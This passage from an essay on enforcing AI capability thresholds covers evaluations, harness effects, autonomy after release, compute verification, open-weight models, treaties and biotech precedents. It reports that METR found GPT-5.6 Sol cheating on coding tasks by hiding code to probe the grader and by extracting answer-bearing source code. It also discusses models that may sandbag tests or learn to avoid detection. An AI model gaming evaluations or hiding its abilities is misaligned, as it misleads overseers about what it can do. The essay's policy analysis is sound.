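A threshold could instead depend on what a model can do in tests. This is closer to what people fear, but developers can test a model only after training it or at intervals during training. The same model can also get very different test results.

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its early submissions to find out how METR would mark the final one, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

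| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

If a law banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol would be legal under METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, and illegal under the other two, which count it as success or discard the attempts. Counting cheating as failure gives a cheating model a lower score than an honest model of the same ability, so a developer close to the threshold would benefit from the cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

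METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other OpenAI test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. Experts can reasonably form an opinion this way, but it would be a weak basis for a prison sentence. OpenAI could also have legally blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

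Results also depend on the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for Astra with standard software, which is the same for every company's model and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. It scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

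These differences are easy to miss. OpenAI had already announced in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that settings of this kind greatly improved Sol's results. But TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its reporters compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Sol had used the standard software.

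Both of Astra's scores are correct. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, while OpenAI's shows more of what Astra can do. A regulator concerned about danger would want the highest score anyone could obtain, but somebody may write better software after the test, so a test score is a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment but did not report that Sol had hidden its abilities. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

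### Autonomy after release

A model's autonomy depends on its permissions and the software around it, so a user can change how autonomous it is after release. For example, a shop might use a model that drafts refunds and waits for an employee to approve each payment. If the manager changes a setting from "ask" to "allow", the model will pay customers without approval, and its developer may never find out.

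Models can also write new tools for themselves. In a third ARC-AGI-3 set-up, Astra could run its own code. For one game it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then others to handle combat and predict patrols' movements. An inspector's list of the tools an agent had at release could soon be out of date.

There is no agreed unit of autonomy either. An inspector could count how many actions an agent takes for each human approval, but one approval might cover a single payment and another a month of bookkeeping. Feng and colleagues' proposed certificates would help only if someone noticed each time a user changed an agent's tools or operating environment.

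Regulating how people use agents may be easier than setting a limit for developers. A bank can refuse large payments that no person has authorised, and an inspector can examine a hospital's permission settings and logs. But this approach relies on organisations that keep records and want to stay in business, so it would do little about a criminal who runs an agent at home.

### Data centres and downloaded models

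Large training runs are hard to hide because they use tens of thousands of specialised chips, as much electricity as a town, and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could record who buys them. But a company can use the same data centre to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and a satellite photograph does not show which it is doing.

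In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether they matched the developer's records. If inspectors check one chip in a thousand at random, and any chip in a forbidden run would give it away, their chance of catching a run on *n* chips is

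1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of inspection is nearly 100% for 10,000 chips, 63% for 1,000 and about 10% for 100, so training methods that need fewer chips help people avoid inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, if training efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would have to check more chips or monitor smaller clusters, and they would have to do so sooner if AI systems speed up research into training methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

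Open-weight models pose a separate problem because their developers publish the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, connect it to other software or train it to ignore its safeguards. A government cannot recall copies already downloaded, although it can forbid the next release. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill tomorrow, people could still run Amazon's Ergo on their own machines. A limit on open-weight models therefore has to apply before release.

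Penalties also have to matter to large companies. When New York amended its law, it cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. The original law covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute, so the new maximum would be less than 3% of that cost.

### Checking other countries

Governments have enforced a numerical threshold on each other before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each could estimate the size of the other's explosions from the shaking of the ground. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought the rock beneath the Soviet test site made explosions seem larger than they were. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after scientists from each country had measured an explosion at the other's site.

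Unlike an underground nuclear test, an AI training run can't be detected by seismometers in another country. An agreement on AI would probably need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside data centres from the beginning, and companies would worry about losing trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining it.

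The United States and China have begun talking about AI but are far from inspections. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump met Xi Jinping in September. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

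An incident channel lets one government warn the other about an accident, but it does not show either one what AI systems the other is training. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign a treaty letting inspectors into each other's missile bases until 1987. Governments that think superintelligence is a few years away would have to move much faster, and each would suspect the other of using the talks to catch up.

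### Asilomar and human cloning

Biologists have limited their own research at least twice. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. The following February about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would be postponed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules based on this agreement in 1976, then relaxed them as experience showed that most of the work was safe.

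The pause held partly because it was short and the scientists expected to resume. They belonged to a small field and relied heavily on public grants, which the NIH could withdraw. Hardly any companies had a product at stake. Leading AI developers have investors and customers waiting, and they don't need a public grant to continue. Berg wrote in 2008 that it is too late for this kind of agreement once company scientists dominate a field. The biologists could also test a safeguard by checking whether a weakened bacterium died outside the laboratory. AI developers have no comparable safeguard for superintelligence.

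The limit on human cloning is closer to a fixed ban. Scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and dozens of countries then outlawed the cloning of babies. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby, even in the United States, which has no federal ban. But few people have had much reason to try. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried the same method on humans could expect many miscarriages and sick babies. Most people who want a child have better options. The limit is also easy to define, because a DNA test can show whether a baby is a clone.

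Superintelligence could make its owner very rich, and developers may approach it through many small improvements, with no obvious point to stop. The restraint on cloning is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would give up something they badly want.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, despite a broad consensus that it was too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and other scientists did not rush to copy him. The limit on embryo editing could survive one violation because the harm was confined to a few children. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that a single violation of that ban could kill everyone.

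### An imprecise limit, like a speed limit

Defenders of thresholds reply that a limit can be useful without being precise. A driver doing 75 miles an hour on an empty motorway may be safer than one doing 60 in fog, but a speed limit still saves lives, because drivers know it in advance and police can measure it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) presents compute as an initial filter. Regulators would use it to select models, and then examine what those models can do.

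This works well when mistakes do little harm. If a transparency law covers a harmless model, its developer writes an unnecessary report. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Banning a harmless medical model could deprive patients of a useful tool, and a ban that missed a dangerous model could allow the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

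Speed limits also succeed by making accidents less common, and one speeding driver cannot kill everyone. Suppose a threshold has a 95% chance of stopping each dangerous AI project, independently of the others. If developers start ten such projects, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That success rate would be excellent against ordinary cyberattacks, but it might not be enough for someone who expects the first failure to be permanent.

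A car at 70 miles an hour will also be about as dangerous next year as it is today. A speed limit that had to keep up with a threefold improvement each year would fall from 70 miles an hour to 23 after one year and to 8 after two.

A fixed compute cap could still delay dangerous models. If such a model would need 10²⁷ operations today and every country enforced MIRI's cap of 10²⁴, better methods would have to reduce the requirement a thousandfold. That would take 6.3 years if efficiency improved 3x a year, or 1.7 years at 60x a year. The cap might slow this progress, because researchers could no longer run the large experiments that many improvements seem to depend on. Governments could also lower the cap as methods improved, but each reduction would affect more harmless projects, and governments might eventually have to inspect university laboratories and gaming computers.
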